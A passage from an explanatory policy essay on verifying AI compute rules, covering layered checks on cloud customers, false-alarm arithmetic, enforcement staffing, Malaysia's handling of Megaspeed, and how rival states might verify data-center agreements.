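Harack and colleagues make the same calculation with two stronger checks. A violator who has a 20 percent chance of evading one and a 5 percent chance of evading the other has a 1 percent chance of evading both.

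It is difficult to make the checks independent. Suppose the first check is a provider's review of a customer's ownership, the second compares customer lists between providers, and the third adds up each customer's jobs. All three rely on the same customer record. Suppose also that they caught 50, 40 and 30 percent of offenders in trials with accurate records, but that half of the real offenders have a false record good enough to defeat all three. Together, the checks then catch 79 percent of the other half, or about 40 percent of all offenders, which is less than the 50 percent expected from the first check alone.

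A regulator should prefer a new kind of evidence to another check of the same kind. A shell company's paperwork can fool the bank, the cloud provider and the export agency together, but it doesn't change the power reading or what the technician who installed the servers remembers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* applies this principle in a design with six layers, each meant to be able to detect violations without the others: security features on the chip, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and intelligence.

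Human sources also make the technical tools harder to defeat. A government that wanted to build a secret weakness into a chip would need designers and factory staff, any of whom might reveal it. Harack and colleagues similarly suggest using one tool to protect another, which they call compound verification. For example, confidential computing fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key, so inspectors could make extraction harder by monitoring the chips from the factory to the data center.

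### Most flagged customers will be innocent

Adding checks also adds false alarms. Suppose that cloud providers have 10,000 customers large enough to matter, that 10 of them are illicit, and that a screen catches 90 percent of illicit customers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. It flags

0.90 × 10 + 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 9 + 200 = 209 customers.

Nine of the 209 flagged customers are illicit, and the screen misses one other illicit customer. This is an excellent screen by most standards, but about 96 percent of the customers it flags are honest, so a provider that closed all 209 accounts would punish 200 honest businesses.

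A second check makes the list usable if it relies on different evidence. With the same error rates, it leaves about eight illicit customers and four innocent ones, so two-thirds of those still flagged are illicit. However, nearly two of the ten illicit customers now escape detection. If the second check uses the same customer record as the first, it will probably flag most of the same innocent customers.

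The response should match the strength of the evidence. For treaties, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, then closer monitoring, a temporary shutdown of the cluster, and partial penalties. A national regulator could use a similar sequence, but a customer that needs only a few more weeks to finish training could do so while the regulator is still requesting clarification.

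### Who would do the checking?

Somebody has to investigate the 209 customers from this single screen. If each case takes two weeks, one officer would need about eight years. Many cases would take far longer because they would involve companies registered in several countries.

In the United States, the work would fall mainly to the Bureau of Industry and Security. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, put its budget at about $200 million, which had to cover all American export controls, including those on chips. The Megaspeed contracts that Reuters reviewed were worth more than 60 times that budget. The bureau now also has to review licenses for rented compute, and if the Chip Security Act passes, it will have to write and enforce rules under that law. Its most valuable investment may be ordinary investigators who know the region and its languages.

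Better records could save some of that labor. If chip sellers, landlords and cloud providers used the same identifier for each chip and each ultimate customer, a computer could find many of the mismatches. Investigators would still have to work out who is lying. An agency that relied on host countries for the records would also need those countries' cooperation.

Malaysia shows how such cooperation works. A day before the remote-access rule took effect, Johari said that data centers should comply with the new American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On his ministry's instructions, operators were also told not to host or serve Megaspeed or the six companies listed with it. But the ministry had not issued an official notice about the rule, because it was waiting for Washington to clarify the rule. On November 12 the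 minister had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, but later that month he said government agencies were checking the company.

Malaysia has economic reasons to hesitate. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was its largest foreign investor, and China and Singapore tied for second. Malaysia wants to stay a trusted buyer of American chips without driving away Chinese customers, so it will probably cooperate against named companies and be slower to search for unnamed ones. The planned disclosures would also go to the Malaysian government. Johari said that American officials could ask it for confirmation, but that would not give them access to the records themselves.

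A host country that could buy equally good chips elsewhere would have less reason to collect data for Washington.

### Could rival states verify one another?

The United States can refuse to sell chips to Malaysia, but it has much less leverage over China's own data centers, and neither the US nor the Chinese government would let the other read its companies' code. Harack and colleagues asked which agreements rivals could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

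| Agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing chips or knowledge about risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

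Their optimism about data centers rests on a building that neither side controls alone. It would work roughly as follows:

1. As a data center runs its jobs, trusted hardware produces a "commitment" for the code, weights and data, which is a short string calculated from them. Nobody can read the data from the string, but any later change to the data would no longer match it.
2. The operator sends the real data, encrypted, to a neutral data center that both governments built, inspected and guard together.
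3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitments and run the agreed tests, some of which the operator hasn't seen.
4. Only the results leave the building.

The commitments could come from the confidential computing features of existing chips or from new equipment on the network. If both were used, breaking a chip's key wouldn't be enough to cheat. But the two methods aren't fully independent, because they rely on the same neutral data center and the same physical inspections. Someone who secretly compromised that building might defeat both, so it would be unwise to simply multiply their failure rates.

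Rivals would find new features on the chips harder to accept than separate monitoring devices. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and there is no known way to examine them all without destroying the chip. China couldn't be sure that an American-designed meter contained nothing else, and the United States would have the same doubt about a Chinese one. Separate devices can be simple enough for both sides to check. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install them in as little as several months. That seems optimistic for equipment that has to withstand a government's best hackers, and they say that the network version needs more research. Work on the device that let American inspectors check Soviet missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 began years before the signing.

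Governments could make the first steps less frightening by delaying disclosure. Each could commit to a list of its sites in the same coded form, then reveal individual entries when challenged. The delay could shrink as trust grew. But a false list might go unnoticed until the first challenge.

For now, rivals can probably detect each other's largest data centers from satellite images, power infrastructure and intelligence, and roughly estimate their capacity. They can't verify what those sites are training, and they could easily miss a training run spread over many small sites. An agreement signed today would therefore have to cover things visible from outside, such as the construction of very large data centers, or rely on inspectors both governments agree to admit.
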